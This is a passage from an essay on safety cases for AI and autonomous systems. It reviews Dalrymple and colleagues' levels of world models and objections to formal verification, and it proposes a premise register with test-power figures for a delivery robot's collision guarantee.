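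Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data. At level 2, a machine generates causal models, and people check that it gives enough weight to models scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts audit the whole model. At level 4, a proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

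The first three levels mainly describe how well people can inspect a model. Inspection helps them find premises but does not make those premises true. The robot's table of transition rates is easy to audit, but an audit in March cannot establish what the rates will be in April.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behavior both accurately and understandably, so they suggest that engineers specify a set of possible behaviors and verify safety for every one of them. For example, the operators could drop the premise that people step into the aisle on a certain share of the robot's passages, and assume only that nobody moves faster than 2 meters per second. On a dry floor, a robot traveling at 2 meters per second stops in about 0.34 seconds. In that time it travels 0.34 meters and a person can approach by 0.68 meters, so it has to start braking when anyone ahead is within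 about one meter, plus an allowance for its reaction time. The new premise is much easier to defend, but the robot will stop more often.

They also want engineers to be able to monitor the model's premises during use. In their example of an autonomous car, monitors check whether the assumptions about the car's operating conditions still hold, and the car switches to a backup if they do not.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. A skeptic of formal verification can answer that the stated uncertainty is another premise, since somebody has to supply the error rate ε. The skeptic can also say that a system may carry out a plan by correcting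 its mistakes along the way, which does not require a model that bounds the harm from every possible action. Even if the system contains an accurate model, people may not be able to read it.

The skeptic's answers are strongest for social systems and weakest for simple physical ones. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point. They expect engineers to use stronger models for machinery than for people, and note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

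### A premise register for the robot

The operators could collect what they know about each premise in a register attached to the safety case. The table shows one entry, for a certificate covering the 90 days after the 30-day recording. The last column shows which fields follow established practice and which are proposed.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | On each of the 90 days, the collision rate at the junction is at most 0.32 percentage points above its average during the recording. | Established |
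| Step that uses it | The verifier uses a rate of 1.61% instead of 1.29%, which gives a worst case of 15% for a delivery with ten passages. | Established |
| Test and smallest detectable departure | A comparison of the two halves of the log has a 95% chance of detecting a change of 0.72 points. | Proposal |
| Untested remainder | The 90 days themselves, a jump in the last few hundred visits, and conditions absent from the log. | Proposal |
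| Supporting argument | Tire wear adds at most 0.3 points in total. The software stays frozen, and the robot stops when its sensor detects water. | Established |
| Effect if false | The chance of a collision per delivery is 18% at a rate of 2%, and 46% at a rate of 6%. | Partly established |
| Monitor | A chart of collisions, which detects a rise to 1.6% after about eight days on average, and a weekly test of the moisture sensor. | Partly established |
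| Condition for withdrawal | An alarm on the chart, a failed sensor test, a software update, or the end of the 90 days. | Partly established |

When the operators fill in this entry, they find that tire wear may use up 0.3 of the 0.32 points allowed for all causes of change combined, leaving 0.02 for everything else, including floors that the moisture sensor misses. If wear builds up evenly over a year, it adds only about 0.09 points in the 105 days from the middle of the recording to the end of the certificate, which leaves 0.23. The guarantee may then depend on wear building up evenly, so the operators should ask the manufacturer for tests on partly worn tires.

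An entry for the Markov property would use part of the same margin. Suppose the collision rate is 0.1 points above average for robots arriving from the loading bay and 0.1 points below average for those from the charging dock. That leaves only 0.22 points for changes over time for robots from the loading bay. Even if the routes do not differ at all, the operators would need about 107,000 visits to have a 90% chance of showing with an equivalence test that they differ by no more than 0.2 points. That is almost a year of operation, which gives the rate more time to drift. The operators would also have to state in the entry that the test compares only two routes and does not cover other kinds of history.

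If staff had steered the robot by remote control during the recording, the register would also need an entry for hidden causes. The premise would be that staff did not react to anything that affects collisions and is missing from the log. Under "test and smallest detectable departure" the operators would have to write "none", since they could not detect a violation from the log. A reader who sees "none" there knows that the premise rests entirely on the supporting argument.

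The fields marked as established have counterparts in existing methods. GSN already lets developers attach an assumption to the step that needs it, and assurance claim points give them a place for the supporting argument. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for each remaining doubt, although Barrett and colleagues found no method for doing this. Monitors are common, but engineers do not always connect them to a particular premise. The template that Barrett and colleagues studied has a withdrawal condition that requires the developer to take the model offline within a day if the main safety claim becomes false.

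The main proposal is to report the smallest departure from a premise that a test would probably detect, alongside what the test did not cover. Statisticians have long calculated the power of tests, but the tests on patients, trainee doctors and drivers were reported without this figure for the real data. The figure lets a reader see that the drift test is too weak for the margin in the robot's guarantee.

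The operators should also state the conditions in the same sentence as the result, because a decision-maker may read only that sentence. "The robot is safe with 99% confidence" is misleading. An accurate version is "If the premises in the register hold, the chance of a collision in a delivery with ten passages is at most 15%, with 99% statistical confidence, until the certificate expires or a withdrawal condition occurs."
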